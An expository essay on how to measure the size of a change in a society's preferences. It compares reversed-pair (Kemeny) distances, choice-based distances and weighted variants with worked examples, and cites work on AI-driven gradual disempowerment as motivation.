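# Measuring the size of a change in collective preferences

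## Why influence over outcomes needs a measure of preference change

Social choice theory is the branch of economics and political philosophy that studies how many people's preferences turn into one collective decision, such as an election result or a public budget. Most work in the field takes these preferences as given and examines what decision should follow from them. A smaller body of work measures the size of a change in collective preferences as the distance between two sets of preferences, such as those of the same people in two different years. There are several ways to calculate this distance, and they can conflict even with three people and three options.

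One way to measure how much a society's wishes influence what happens to it is to see how outcomes respond when those wishes change. The society has a lot of influence if outcomes move a long way after a small change in wishes, and little if they barely move after a large one. This test requires a measure of how much the wishes have changed.

### Terms and a small example

An option is one of the outcomes that people compare, such as a candidate, a tax rate or a hospital site. The literature also calls options "alternatives" or "candidates". A ranking is one person's ordering of the options from best to worst, without ties unless the text mentions them. Rankings carry only ordinal information, which is the order of the options without the size of the gaps between them. A utility vector has a number for how strongly the person favours each option, so it also carries cardinal information, which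 is the relative size of the gaps. For options a, b and c, the utility vectors (10, 9, 0) and (10, 1, 0) give the same ranking, with a first, b second and c last. But a person with the first vector finds b nearly as good as a, while a person with the second finds b nearly as bad as c.

A profile lists each person's preferences at one time. A social choice rule turns a profile into a collective choice or ranking. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025) describe rules that produce a ranking as functions that turn individual preferences into a single preference, which they interpret as society's. Majority voting between two options is the simplest case.

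Now take three people who value a, b and c as follows:

| | a | b | c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10 | 9 | 0 | a, b, c |
| Second person | 4 | 10 | 0 | b, a, c |
| Third person | 10 | 9 | 0 | a, b, c |

The first person's preferences start at (10, 9, 0) and move to (9, 10, 0) in change X and to (10, 1, 0) in change Y. Nobody else's preferences change in either case.

X reverses one pair of options, since the first person now puts b above a, and it moves that person's utilities for a and b by 1 point each, or 2 points in total. Y reverses no pair but moves the utility of b by 8 points. Y is therefore the larger change if one adds up utility points, but if one counts reversed pairs, X is larger and Y is no change. The disagreement matters in practice because X changes which of a and b the majority prefers, while Y changes which has the higher total utility.

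### Influence as a ratio

Some recent interest in this problem comes from worries about AI. A 2025 paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that incremental advances in AI could make the economy, culture and nation-states less reliant on human labour and thought, weakening human influence over them, and that this influence should be measured. In its account, explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice would weaken, as would the looser fit with human preferences that exists because these systems need human participation. The paper does not define a unit for how much the preferences themselves change.

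Without a unit for preference change, we can say that outcomes respond to what people want, but not how strongly. Suppose a town's residents come to want more parks, and the share of its budget that goes to parks rises by 2 percentage points. Twenty years later they again come to want more parks, and the share again rises by 2 points. We can't tell from the budget figures alone whether the residents have as much influence as before, because that depends on the relative size of the two shifts in their wishes. If the second shift was twice as large as the first, the town became half as responsive, and if it was half as large, the town became twice as responsive.

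Sensitivity is the name for the quantity that settles this:

sensitivity = change in the outcome ÷ size of the change in preferences that produced it

If the choice of unit in the denominator only rescales preference change, it doesn't affect comparisons between towns or decades. Doubling the unit, for example, doubles every sensitivity. Comparisons can change when two measures order the changes differently, as with X and Y. Suppose X and Y each moved some outcome by one unit. Measured in utility points, the sensitivities are 1/2 and 1/8, so the society was four times as responsive to X. Measured in reversed pairs, the sensitivity to X is 1, but the sensitivity to Y is 1 divided by 0, which is undefined, because Y reversed no pairs.

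*Power and Luck* (2012) recounts the political theorist Brian Barry's reason to doubt that we can avoid the denominator by checking how often people get what they want. Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you do try. A population whose government happens to share its tastes is lucky, but that luck is little evidence of its power. Barry took power to be counterfactual, so an actor has more of it when the actor is decisive across a wider range of unfavourable preference distributions. The measurement problem remains, because comparing two such ranges requires a way to say which is wider, and that seems to call for some measure over preference profiles.

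Other approaches don't measure preference change, but they address a different question. In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of people's capacity to shape collective outcomes. They propose three metrics based on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a choice if they agree. The metrics are the distribution of these coalitions, the size of the smallest ones and who belongs to them. In their model, erosion ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. In the example above, under majority voting, any two of the three people form a minimal decisive coalition, and this remains true after X and after Y. The metrics therefore describe who could determine an outcome, and would immediately reflect a loss of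 voting rights, but they do not measure how far the outcome moves when a given set of people come to want something else. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) likewise starts from power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, which concerns what a person can achieve rather than what happens when their goals change.

### What a distance must satisfy

A measure of the size of a change is a distance between the preferences before and the preferences after. Mathematicians reserve the word metric for a distance that meets four conditions, which Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2026), in *How Similar Are Two Elections?*, state for any function d and any items x, y and z:

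1. d(x, y) is never negative.
2. d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are identical.
3. d(x, y) = d(y, x).
4. d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

The third condition means that a change and its reversal have the same size. The fourth, the triangle inequality, means that the sizes of successive changes add up to at least the size of the direct change. For example, the first person's utilities could go from (10, 9, 0) to (10, 1, 0) by way of (9, 10, 0). The two steps measure 2 and 10 utility points, for a total of 12, while the direct change measures 8. Without this condition, one could make a change look smaller by taking an extra measurement partway through.

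The second condition, that only identical items are at distance zero, causes the most difficulty here. A pseudometric meets the other three conditions and gives every item distance zero from itself, but it also gives distance zero to some pairs of different items. Counting reversed pairs is a metric on rankings, because two different rankings always disagree on at least one pair. On utilities it is only a pseudometric, because (10, 9, 0) and (10, 1, 0) produce the same ranking and are therefore at distance zero. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the extra information in the utilities is real and whether outcomes should respond to it.

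Social choice theorists needed distances between profiles decades before the debate about gradual disempowerment. In 1987 Baigent proposed that a good rule should preserve proximity. As Lahiri explains in *Preservation of Proximity and Merging Functions*, this means that if profile B is closer to profile A than profile C is, then the social ranking for B should also be closer to the ranking for A than the ranking for C is. Baigent measured the distance between two profiles by adding up the distances between each person's preferences in them.

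The condition is impossible to meet, though it sounds mild. Huang (2004), in *Is proximity preservation rational in social choice theory?*, gives a short proof for a slightly stricter version, which requires that if one change in the profile is no larger than another, it never moves the result further than the other does. The only other assumption is that every possible social ranking results from some unanimous profile, which is true of any rule that respects unanimity. The proof goes roughly as follows.

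Suppose the result when everyone holds ranking r differs from the result when everyone holds ranking s. Let m be the profile in which one person holds s and everyone else holds r. By assumption, there is a ranking t such that the all-t profile gives the same result as m. With N people, the distance from m to the all-t profile is (N − 1) × d(r, t) + d(s, t). By the triangle inequality, this is at least d(r, s), which is the distance from m to the all-r profile. The all-r profile is therefore no further from m than the all-t profile, which has the same result as m. By the condition, the all-r profile must have that result too, so switching the first person from r to s did not change the result. Switching a second person from r to s is a change of the same size, so it cannot change the result either. Repeating this until everyone holds s gives the same result as when everyone holds r, which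 contradicts the choice of r and s.

The argument works for any metric on individual preferences, so measuring one person's change differently will not avoid the result. Huang also proves the result for Baigent's own version, where the first change must be strictly smaller, provided there are at least three people. Huang suggests that the condition may be unreasonable to demand, since such weak assumptions already rule it out. Duddy and Piggins (2011), in *The proximity condition*, tried a different requirement, that when a profile moves closer to one person's point of view, the social choice must not move further from it. They found that only dictatorships meet this requirement among functions that combine individual scores and do not depend on the scale's zero point or unit.

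If a rule were equally sensitive to every change in preferences, smaller changes would always have smaller effects. Huang's proof excludes this for rules that respect unanimity when the size of a change is a person-by-person sum, so no such rule has constant sensitivity. Any single figure for a society's influence must therefore be an average over many changes or a figure for one particular change.

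### Three decisions and four answers

Any measure of collective preference change must specify how to measure one person's change, how to combine different people's changes, and whether it matters who changed. Baigent's sum is one way to do this, but there are alternatives for each of the three choices.

Faliszewski and colleagues use three distances between one person's old and new rankings. The discrete distance is 1 if the ranking changed at all and 0 otherwise. The swap distance is the number of swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn the old ranking into the new one, which equals the number of reversed pairs. The Spearman distance adds up how many places each option moved. If the person's preferences are given as utility vectors, one can also use the total movement in utility points.

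| Measure of the first person's change | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete distance | 1 | 0 |
| Swap distance | 1 | 0 |
| Spearman distance | 2 | 0 |
| Utility points | 2 | 8 |

All three ranking distances are zero for Y, so the main difference in this example is between ordinal and cardinal information. With more options, the ranking distances can also differ from one another.

X and Y involve only one person, so they leave open how to combine changes across people. Suppose that in one society three people each reverse one pair, while in another a single person goes from a, b, c to c, b, a, reversing all three pairs, and two others don't change. The sum is 3 in both societies, but the largest individual change is 1 in the first and 3 in the second, and the number of people who changed is 3 in the first and 1 in the second. Even the sum, which looks neutral, makes an interpersonal comparison,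 because it assumes that one person's reversed pair counts as much as anyone else's. With utilities the assumption is stronger, because one person's point has to equal another's. If the first person had reported on a scale ten times as long, Y would be 80 points instead of 8, so some versions first rescale everyone's numbers.

Suppose the first and second person exchange preferences, so that the first now has (4, 10, 0) and the second has (10, 9, 0). Measured person by person, this is a substantial change, with two reversed pairs and 14 utility points, but the collection of preferences is the same. Eckert (2004), in *Proximity Preservation in an Anonymous Framework*, objected that earlier versions of Baigent's condition neglected anonymity, the property of ignoring which person holds which preference. An anonymous measure can pair each person before the change with a person after it so that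 the total change is as small as possible, which gives the exchange a size of zero.

Faliszewski and colleagues match people in this way, but they also allow options to be renamed, because they want to compare elections with different candidates. Renaming would be a mistake in a measure of change over time. If every voter's ranking went from a, b, c to b, a, c, one could swap the names a and b and conclude that nobody had changed their mind.

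Matching people by their preferences rather than their identities is reasonable if outcomes don't depend on who holds which preferences. It is risky when we want to test whether a few people hold all the influence. If a dictator who prefers a swaps preferences with someone who prefers b, the outcome moves from a to b, but an anonymous measure of preference change is zero. A person-by-person measure avoids this problem, but it requires data on the same people at both times, which a survey that draws new respondents each year doesn't provide.

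Four main answers come out of these decisions:

- Count the pairs of options that each person reversed, and add up over people.
- Count only the reversals that could alter a choice, given the feasible set, meaning the options actually available.
- Measure how far each person's utility vector moved, usually after rescaling, and combine the distances.
- Count the people whose preferences changed, however much each of them changed.

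Even the fourth, which looks the simplest, depends on the first decision. After Y, one person has changed if the data are utilities, and nobody has if they are rankings.

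## Counting reversed pairs in rankings

Suppose someone ranks four options a, b, c, d, and ten years later ranks them c, a, d, b. To find the swap distance, we check each of the six pairs for a reversal:

| Pair | Earlier ranking | Later ranking | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a higher | a higher | no |
| a and c | a higher | c higher | yes |
| a and d | a higher | a higher | no |
| b and c | b higher | c higher | yes |
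| b and d | b higher | d higher | yes |
| c and d | c higher | c higher | no |

The distance between the old ranking a, b, c, d and the new ranking c, a, d, b is 3. This is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring options that turns one into the other. Swapping b with c gives a, c, b, d, then swapping a with c gives c, a, b, d, and swapping b with d gives c, a, d, b. Each swap changes only that pair's order, so reversing three pairs takes at least three swaps. Three swaps are enough, because a ranking that differs from its target always has two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them corrects one pair.

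Statisticians know this count through Kendall's *A new measure of rank correlation* (1938), which proposed a coefficient for the relationship between two rankings of the same objects. The coefficient is a rescaled count of reversed pairs that runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Can and Storcken's *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance* (2013) traces the count itself back to a book that Gabriel Cramer published in 1750.

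The mathematician John Kemeny arrived at this measure in 1959 from the question of how to combine a group's rankings into one. As Mirkin and Fenner (2016) recount in *Tied rankings, ordered partitions, and weak orders*, majority voting on pairs of options can produce a cycle. If three people rank three options as ijk, jki and kij, one majority prefers i to j, another j to k, and another k to i. Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking with the smallest total distance from the members' rankings. To define that distance, he set out conditions that any acceptable distance should meet and showed that only one distance meets them. The proof appeared in a 1962 book he wrote with J. Laurie Snell.

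### The maximum, and the sum over people

A set of m options has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and turning a ranking upside down reverses all of them. The maximum distance is therefore 3 for three options, 10 for five and 45 for ten. *Sustained social mobility and the Kemeny rule* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2023) points out that a ranking's distance to any second ranking plus its distance to the reverse of that second ranking always equals the maximum, because each pair is ordered differently in exactly one of the two.

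Dividing the number of reversed pairs by the maximum gives a share between 0 and 1. The change from a, b, c, d to c, a, d, b has a share of one half, which is also the average share for a new ranking drawn at random. A share of one half therefore means that the old ranking is no guide to which of two options the person now prefers, not that half of the old ranking survived.

We measure the change in a whole profile by adding up everyone's reversed pairs, with each pair given the same weight. For n people, the maximum is n × m(m − 1)/2. Change X, in which one of three people reversed one pair out of three, scores 1 out of 9.

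Bossert and colleagues add up distances in the same way over time. To measure how far a revolution permanently changes the ranking of social classes, they compare each later period with the starting one. In their example, the ranking before the revolution is aristocrats, capitalists, workers. It is exactly reversed in the next period, then becomes capitalists, workers, aristocrats, and finally aristocrats, workers, capitalists. The distances from the starting ranking are therefore 3, 2 and 1.

 

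The total is 6 out of a possible 9. The measure compares each period with the start, so a lasting change counts again in every later period and adds more to the total than one that fades.

### Rankings with ties

People often have no preference between two options, and Kemeny's distance covers rankings with ties. In Mirkin and Fenner's account, a pair adds 2 if the two rankings order it oppositely, 1 if it is tied in only one of them, and 0 otherwise. Moving from a, b, c to indifference among all three scores 3, and moving to c, b, a scores 6. The maximum for m options is therefore m(m − 1), double the maximum when each reversed pair counts as 1. Swapping two neighbours scores 2 instead of 1, so anyone comparing sensitivities from two studies has to check which scale each used.

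Ties also make the maximum score depend on a person's initial ranking. Bossert and colleagues give the example of someone who ranks one option above two tied ones. Reversing that ranking scores only 4. Someone who starts out indifferent among all three options can score at most 3, half the maximum for someone who starts with a strict ranking.

### Kemeny's five conditions

- Metric: the distance meets the four conditions for a metric. For example, a change from a, b, c to b, a, c is as large as the change back.
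- Betweenness: if one ranking lies between two others, the distances add up exactly. A ranking lies between two others if it respects everything on which they agree. For example, b, a, c lies between a, b, c and b, c, a, because both put b above c and so does b, a, c. The distance from a, b, c to b, c, a must then equal the distance to b, a, c plus the distance from there.
- Neutrality: the names of the options make no difference. Moving from a, b, c to b, a, c is as large a change as moving from c, a, b to a, c, b.
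- Reducibility: options that keep the same places at the top or bottom don't affect the distance. Moving from a, b, c, d to a, b, d, c is as large a change as moving from c, d to d, c.
- Normalisation: the smallest possible change has size 1. Without ties, that is one swap of neighbours.

Betweenness is the demanding condition. The triangle inequality requires only that the distance between two preferences be no greater than the sum of their distances to any third. Betweenness requires the distance to equal that sum when the third preference lies between the other two. In *Is the Preference of the Majority Representative?*, Bhattacharya and Gravel (2019) describe such a preference as a compromise that respects whatever both sides agree on. They also prove that betweenness implies the triangle inequality if distance is symmetric and is zero only between identical preferences.

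Together with neutrality, betweenness forces every swap of neighbours to have the same size. Take a person who goes from x, y, z to z, y, x. These rankings agree on no pair, so every other ranking lies between them, and there are two shortest routes:

- x, y, z → y, x, z → y, z, x → z, y, x
- x, y, z → x, z, y → z, x, y → z, y, x

Let u be the size of a swap in the top two places and l the size of a swap in the bottom two. By neutrality, these sizes don't depend on which options change places. Two routes lead from x, y, z to z, y, x. One consists of an upper, a lower and another upper swap, and the other of a lower, an upper and another lower swap. By betweenness, the sizes along each route add up to the same distance, so 2u + l = u + 2l, which gives u = l. In longer rankings the same argument works for any three neighbouring places, so all swaps of neighbours have the same size, which normalisation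 sets to 1. A shortest chain of such swaps from one ranking to another reverses each pair they order differently once. By betweenness the sizes of these swaps add up, so the size of the change is the number of reversed pairs.

That argument did not rely on reducibility. In the journal version of their paper, Can and Storcken (2018) show that the other four conditions are enough, with or without ties, and conclude that the distance requires much weaker assumptions than it seems to. Farnoud and Milenkovic (2014), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Constructing Distances for Rank Comparison and Aggregation*, had already proved this for rankings without ties and conjectured that it also holds for rankings with ties.

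Anyone who thinks that changes near the top of a ranking should count for more has to reject betweenness or neutrality. Dropping reducibility, which makes the position of a change irrelevant, is not enough because the remaining assumptions still give the same distance. Farnoud and Milenkovic obtain distances that weight positions by weakening betweenness.

Can and Storcken show that the four remaining conditions are independent by giving, for each condition, a function that violates only that one. Giving double weight to pairs that involve one favoured option violates neutrality, and doubling every distance violates normalisation. The discrete distance, which is 1 for any change, violates betweenness. Going from a, b, c to b, a, c and then to b, c, a takes two changes of size 1, for a total of 2, but the direct change also has size 1.

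Bossert and colleagues object that betweenness already relies on the swap distance, because its wording refers to the number of swaps. This objection seems too strong for the version above, which refers only to the pairs on which rankings agree. Still, someone who doesn't already think of a change of ranking as a sum of small reversals has little reason to accept that distances add up when one ranking lies between two others.

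Bhattacharya and Gravel offer a separate reason to accept betweenness, the condition that distance adds up along compromises. They show that, when cyclic preferences are allowed, the majority's preference has the smallest total distance from everyone's preferences exactly when the distance satisfies betweenness. Someone who regards the majority's preference as representative of the group therefore has some reason to accept betweenness, but someone who doesn't can reject betweenness too.

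### Why its defenders prefer it

The distance's most practical advantage is that it needs only rankings. According to *rankings versus ratings* (2015), a blog post about a conference on decision theory, speakers there said that people find it much harder to give ratings than preferences, and that their ratings are often unreliable. This evidence is second-hand. Using rankings also prevents a longer utility scale from inflating the measured change, because lengthening the scale doesn't alter a person's ranking.

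The unit is also easy to interpret. A distance of 400 means people reversed 400 pairs in total, and we can list who reversed which pairs. Athanasoglou and colleagues cite the distance's axiomatic foundation and intuitive appeal as reasons for using it to model how people judge collective rankings, but they warn that it can have questionable implications for choices.

### What the count leaves out

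A reversed pair counts as 1 whether the person cared about it a lot or hardly at all. Change Y, in which someone came to think much less of their second choice, counts as 0. Weak preferences also create noise. Suppose 500 people can barely choose between a and b, and each ranks one of them first at random in every survey. About 250 of them will reverse the pair between two surveys, although nobody's opinion has changed. These errors don't cancel out, because a distance is never negative, so they inflate the denominator and make the society look less responsive than it is.

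Defenders can answer that surveys should allow ties, which would remove most of this noise. They can also say that strength of preference is irrelevant when the institution uses only rankings, as in a majority vote between two options. That second reply doesn't apply to a budget that depends on how strongly people feel. *Comparing Scores Intended for Ranking*, by Bhamidipati and Pal, defines a generalised version of the distance that also accounts for the gaps between scores, but this version needs the scores, so it loses the main advantage of using rankings.

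The most common complaint about counting reversed pairs is that it ignores where in the ranking a reversal occurs. In *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2022) consider a person who ranks five options and then swaps two neighbours. If the swap is at the top, the person's choice changes in all eight sets of available options that contain both. If it is at the bottom, the choice changes only when those two are the only options available. The distance is the same in both cases. They give an example from the 2020 US presidential election. Two voters who both rank Donald Trump first but disagree about the two minor candidates cast the same vote, while two who disagree only about Trump and Joe Biden vote for different candidates. The distance is the same for both pairs of voters.

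One reply is that some outcomes depend on the whole ranking. If a council funds projects in order until the money runs out, a swap between fourth and fifth place may decide which project goes unfunded. A weaker reply is that we often don't know which options will be available, and a low-ranked option can matter once the favourites drop out. Nishimura and Ok's example already counts every possible set, and the top swap still matters eight times as often.

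Weighting swaps near the top more heavily also has a drawback. If upper swaps count 2 and lower swaps count 1, the two routes from x, y, z to z, y, x have lengths 5 and 4. A person who took the longer route would seem to have made a detour, although they reversed each pair only once.

Counting reversed pairs also ignores how similar the options are. Farnoud and Milenkovic use a ranking of the ten best cities to live in, where Melbourne and Vienna hold the top two places and Toronto and Calgary are neighbours. Swapping Toronto and Calgary leaves the impression of Canada much as it was, while swapping Melbourne and Vienna puts a city on another continent first, but each swap counts as 1. Likewise, a person who reverses their preference between tax rates of 20% and 21% counts as much as one who reverses it between 20% and 60%.

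Ignoring how similar the options are can be defended as neutral. If analysts decide which options are alike, their opinions affect the measure, and options that look alike to them may be very different to the people concerned. This argument is reasonable for parties or hospital sites but weaker for tax rates, which already lie on a numerical scale.

### Splitting an option

Neutrality also makes the result depend on how finely the options are divided. Suppose 1,000 residents of a town rank a park, a library and a pool. In one decade, 100 of them switch from the order park, library, pool to library, park, pool. In the next decade, 150 switch from park, library, pool to park, pool, library. Each of these people reverses one pair, so the total is 100 reversed pairs in the first decade and 150 in the second.

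Suppose the survey had listed two nearly identical parks, and everyone had ranked the northern one just above the southern one. The 100 people who moved the library above the park would then move it above both parks, reversing two pairs each. The 150 people who swapped the library and the pool would still reverse one pair each.

| | One park on the list | Two parks on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs, first decade | 100 | 200 |
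| Reversed pairs, second decade | 150 | 150 |
| Maximum | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of maximum, first decade | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Share of maximum, second decade | 5% | 2.5% |

The residents' opinions are the same in both columns, but the second decade has the larger change in one and the smaller change in the other. Dividing by the maximum doesn't remove the disagreement, since it affects both decades equally. If the town's budget moved by 2 percentage points in each decade, the town would appear more responsive in the first decade under one list and in the second under the other.

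If an option becomes k copies that move together, each reversal that involves it counts k times. The copies also form pairs with each other, and residents who hardly care which park comes first may reverse these pairs at random.

Adding an unrelated fourth option, such as a casino that everyone ranks last in both decades, can also halve every share, because the number of reversed pairs stays the same while the maximum doubles from 3 to 6 per person. Moving a favourite to last place reverses two pairs on a list of three options and nine on a list of ten.

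Kemeny's conditions don't prevent any of this. Only one of them, reducibility, compares lists of different lengths, and it covers only options that keep the same places at the top or bottom.

Defenders can reply that the analyst should fix the list in advance and compare only the options that appear in every survey. This deals with options that come and go, but the analyst still has to decide whether to list one park or two. Defenders could also suggest merging options that everyone ranks next to each other in both periods. That would work in the example, but it fails if even one resident ranks the library between the two parks.

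Weights are more flexible. In *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, a paper motivated by search results, Kumar and Vassilvitskii extend the distance so that items can have different weights. If each park has a weight of one half, the library has a weight of one, and a reversal counts as the product of the two options' weights, moving the library above both parks counts as ½ + ½ = 1. The totals are then 100 and 150 again. However, unequal weights break neutrality, so the distance no longer follows from Kemeny's conditions, and someone has to decide that the two parks are one option. In the example, that decision determines which decade looks more responsive. An analyst who uses the swap distance should therefore report whether the comparison holds for other reasonable lists of options.

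## Counting only the reversals that could change a choice

The swap distance counts every reversal as 1, including reversals that would almost never lead the person to choose differently. An alternative is to measure a change in preferences by how much it changes choices.

In *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, Baldiga and Green (2010) turn this idea into a distance. They assume that the set of available options is random and that each person picks the available option they rank highest. The distance between two rankings is the probability that people who hold them would pick different options. Baldiga and Green had disagreement between two people in mind, but the definition also works for one person's rankings at two times.

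Suppose that in the three-person example the feasible set is equally likely to be {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} or {a, b, c}. Change X, from a, b, c to b, a, c, alters the first person's choice from {a, b} and from {a, b, c}, so it has size 2/4. Change Y still has size 0.

The sum over people is the average number who would choose differently. If 100 people go through a change like X, for example, the sum is 50. One person's change can't exceed 1. A complete reversal of the ranking reaches that maximum because it alters the choice from every set with two or more options.

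### Five options and 26 feasible sets

If a person swaps two neighbouring options in their ranking, their choice from a feasible set changes only if the set contains both options and nothing ranked above them. The set may or may not include lower-ranked options, so if k options lie below the pair, the swap changes the choice from 2^k sets.

Five options form 26 sets with two or more members: 10 pairs, 10 sets of three, 5 sets of four and the full set. For someone who ranks the options a, b, c, d, e, each swap of neighbours changes the choice from this many sets:

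| Options swapped | Pairs (10) | Sets of three (10) | Sets of four (5) | Full set (1) | All sets (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| b and c | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| c and d | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| d and e | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If all 26 sets are equally likely, swapping the top two options has size 8/26, or about 31%, and swapping the bottom two has size 1/26, or about 4%.

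The swap distance is the special case in which the feasible set is always a pair and all pairs are equally likely. A person chooses differently from a pair exactly when they have reversed it, so the probability of a different choice is the number of reversed pairs divided by the total. The swap distance therefore suits settings where people only ever choose between two options.

If every option is always available, only the choice from the full set matters. A change then has size 1 if the person has a new favourite and 0 otherwise, however much they rearranged the rest. This measure fits an election with a fixed ballot and one vote per person.

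Other distributions fall between these cases. If exactly three of the five options are always available, the four swaps in the table have sizes 3/10, 2/10, 1/10 and 0. Swapping d and e has size 0 because any set of three contains something better than both. Baldiga and Green show that the distance is a metric as long as pairs have some chance of being the feasible set. Otherwise it is only a pseudometric, because the distance is zero between two rankings that differ only in the order of the last two options.

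### Changes of more than one swap

We can't measure a larger change by adding up the sizes of the swaps in just any chain, because a chain may alter the same choice twice. Baldiga and Green avoid this with a sorting procedure that alters each choice at most once. A simple way to get the same result is to lift the new favourite to the top one place at a time, then lift the new second choice to second place, and so on. Each time the choice from a set changes, it changes to the person's final choice from that set, so it never changes again.

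The earlier change from a, b, c, d to c, a, d, b works like this:

1. Lift c above b, in the middle of the ranking. This changes 2 choices.
2. Lift c above a, at the top. This changes 4.
3. Lift d above b, at the bottom. This changes 1.

The person's choice has changed in 7 of the 11 sets with two or more options (64%), although they reversed only half of the pairs.

This procedure also answers the earlier objection that heavier weights near the top give the two routes from x, y, z to z, y, x different lengths. With three options, a swap at the top changes two choices and a swap at the bottom changes one. The longer route, through y, x, z and y, z, x, is a detour because the person's choice from the full set changes twice, from x to y and then to z. On the other route, through x, z, y and z, x, y, that choice changes once, from x to z.

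### What these distances give up

Baldiga and Green weaken Kemeny's betweenness condition by requiring distances to add up only along paths that change each choice at most once. They keep neutrality and require a swap higher in the ranking to count at least as much as one lower down. The resulting distance has one weight for each position, and the weights never increase from top to bottom.

Baldiga and Green say that every such distance is the probability of choosing differently for some distribution over feasible sets. This seems too strong. Suppose that, with four options, swaps at the top, middle and bottom have weights 2, 2 and 1. The bottom swap affects one pair, so each pair has weight 1. The middle swap affects one pair and one set of three, so each set of three also has weight 1. The top swap affects one pair, two sets of three and the full set. The pair and the two sets of three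 already add up to 3, so the full set would need a weight of −1 to bring the total down to 2. Probabilities can't be negative, so choice-based weights must drop at least as sharply near the top as near the bottom.

Nishimura and Ok reach nearly the same measure without probabilities. For each feasible set, they list the best options under the old preferences and under the new ones, and count the options that appear on only one list. They call the sum of these counts over all sets the top-difference semimetric ("semimetric" here means pseudometric). With strict rankings, each set where the choice changes adds 2, one for the old pick and one for the new. In the five-option example, the top swap therefore scores 16 and the bottom swap scores 2, out of a maximum of 52. Dividing these scores by 52 gives Baldiga and Green's probability when all sets are equally likely.

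Nishimura and Ok's version has the advantage of also covering ties. Suppose someone ranks a, b, c, d and then either moves to a, d, c, b or becomes indifferent among all four options. Both changes measure 6 on Kemeny's scale for rankings with ties. In the first case, the person's choice changes only in the four sets of two or more options that exclude a, so Nishimura and Ok's measure is 8. In the second case, every option becomes acceptable in every set, and their measure is 17.

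It isn't clear that a measure of influence should count indifference as such a large change. A person who has become indifferent would still accept their old choice from every set, so they give the town no reason to do anything differently. If many residents become indifferent, the denominator grows, and the town looks unresponsive for leaving things as they are.

Nishimura and Ok derive their measure from four conditions:

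- Distances add up along steps that bring the old preferences closer to the new ones. The steps must never make an option one of the best in a set if it was not one of the best there before and will not be afterwards.
- When a person starts or stops ranking a above b, the size of the change is proportional to the number of sets in which b stops or starts being one of the best options.
- Only strict preferences count, so two preferences with the same strict part are at distance zero.
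- The smallest step has size 1, whichever options it involves.

The additivity condition is a narrower version of Kemeny's betweenness. The condition on the size of a step conflicts with Kemeny's reducibility, under which options that stay at the bottom don't affect the distance. If a and b are the only options, swapping them changes only the choice from {a, b}. If c ranks below them, the swap also changes the choice from {a, b, c}. The step-size condition comes close to stating the result, so the four conditions seem to me to clarify what the measure assumes more than they justify it.

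The analyst can drop the requirement that the smallest step always has size 1, and can then give each option its own weight. Nishimura and Ok suggest that a political analyst might give the two main tickets in the 2020 US election more weight than the minor ones, whatever the voters think.

### Choosing the weights directly

Other researchers attach weights to positions without mentioning feasible sets. As Nishimura and Ok explain, Burak Can's *Weighted distances between preferences* (2014) and Farnoud and Milenkovic both assign a weight to swapping adjacent alternatives at each position. The distance between two rankings is the lowest total weight of any chain of swaps that turns one into the other. *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation* (2012) shows that these are exactly the distances that satisfy a relaxed set of Kemeny's conditions. In its proof, distances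 only need to add up through at least one ranking between two others, instead of through all of them.

This approach is more flexible because its weights can follow any pattern. Farnoud and Milenkovic point out that readers of a ranking of a hundred cities may care most about the best ten and the worst ten. Likewise, voters may care mainly about keeping one party out of office. A choice-based measure can't give the most weight to both ends, because a swap at the bottom never changes more choices than a swap higher up. This is a serious limitation if a society decides by letting people veto their least preferred option.

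The drawback is that someone has to choose the weights. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) raises this problem with Kumar and Vassilvitskii's position weights, which need almost as many parameters as there are options, with no obvious way to set them. It compares them with a distance that counts the sets of up to k options for which two rankings lead to different choices. When k is three or more, no setting of the position weights gives an equivalent distance. Some analysts pick a pattern. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026), for example, uses weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so that the same local change counts less near the bottom.

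Nishimura and Ok's result gives one reason to count each swap of neighbours twice as much as the swap one place below it. With such weights, the weighted distance for strict rankings is the same as their unweighted measure. The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 in the five-option example follow this pattern. Once the options have unequal weights, Nishimura and Ok's measure doesn't match any weighted distance of Can's kind.

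*On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (Aveni, Crippa and Principi, 2024) combines most of these ideas. Its distance is a sum over every set of two or more options. Each set contributes the total weight of the options that are the pick in only one of the two rankings, multiplied by a weight that depends on the size of the set. With equal option weights, putting all the size weight on pairs gives the swap distance (apart from scale), and weighting all sizes equally gives Nishimura and Ok's measure. The paper's conditions don't include neutrality, so analysts can give options different weights.

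Option weights can help when position is a poor guide to importance. Rast, in *Perspectival Disagreement*, describes politicians who rank four responses to a country that is secretly building nuclear weapons: sanctions, diplomatic pressure, a threat of military intervention, and air strikes without warning. If the two military responses come last, swapping them counts as the smallest possible change. But Rast argues that their order may matter more than the order of sanctions and diplomacy, because lives are at stake. With four options, swapping the top two changes four times as many choices as swapping the bottom two, so the military options would need more than four times the combined weight of sanctions and diplomacy for their swap to count for more.

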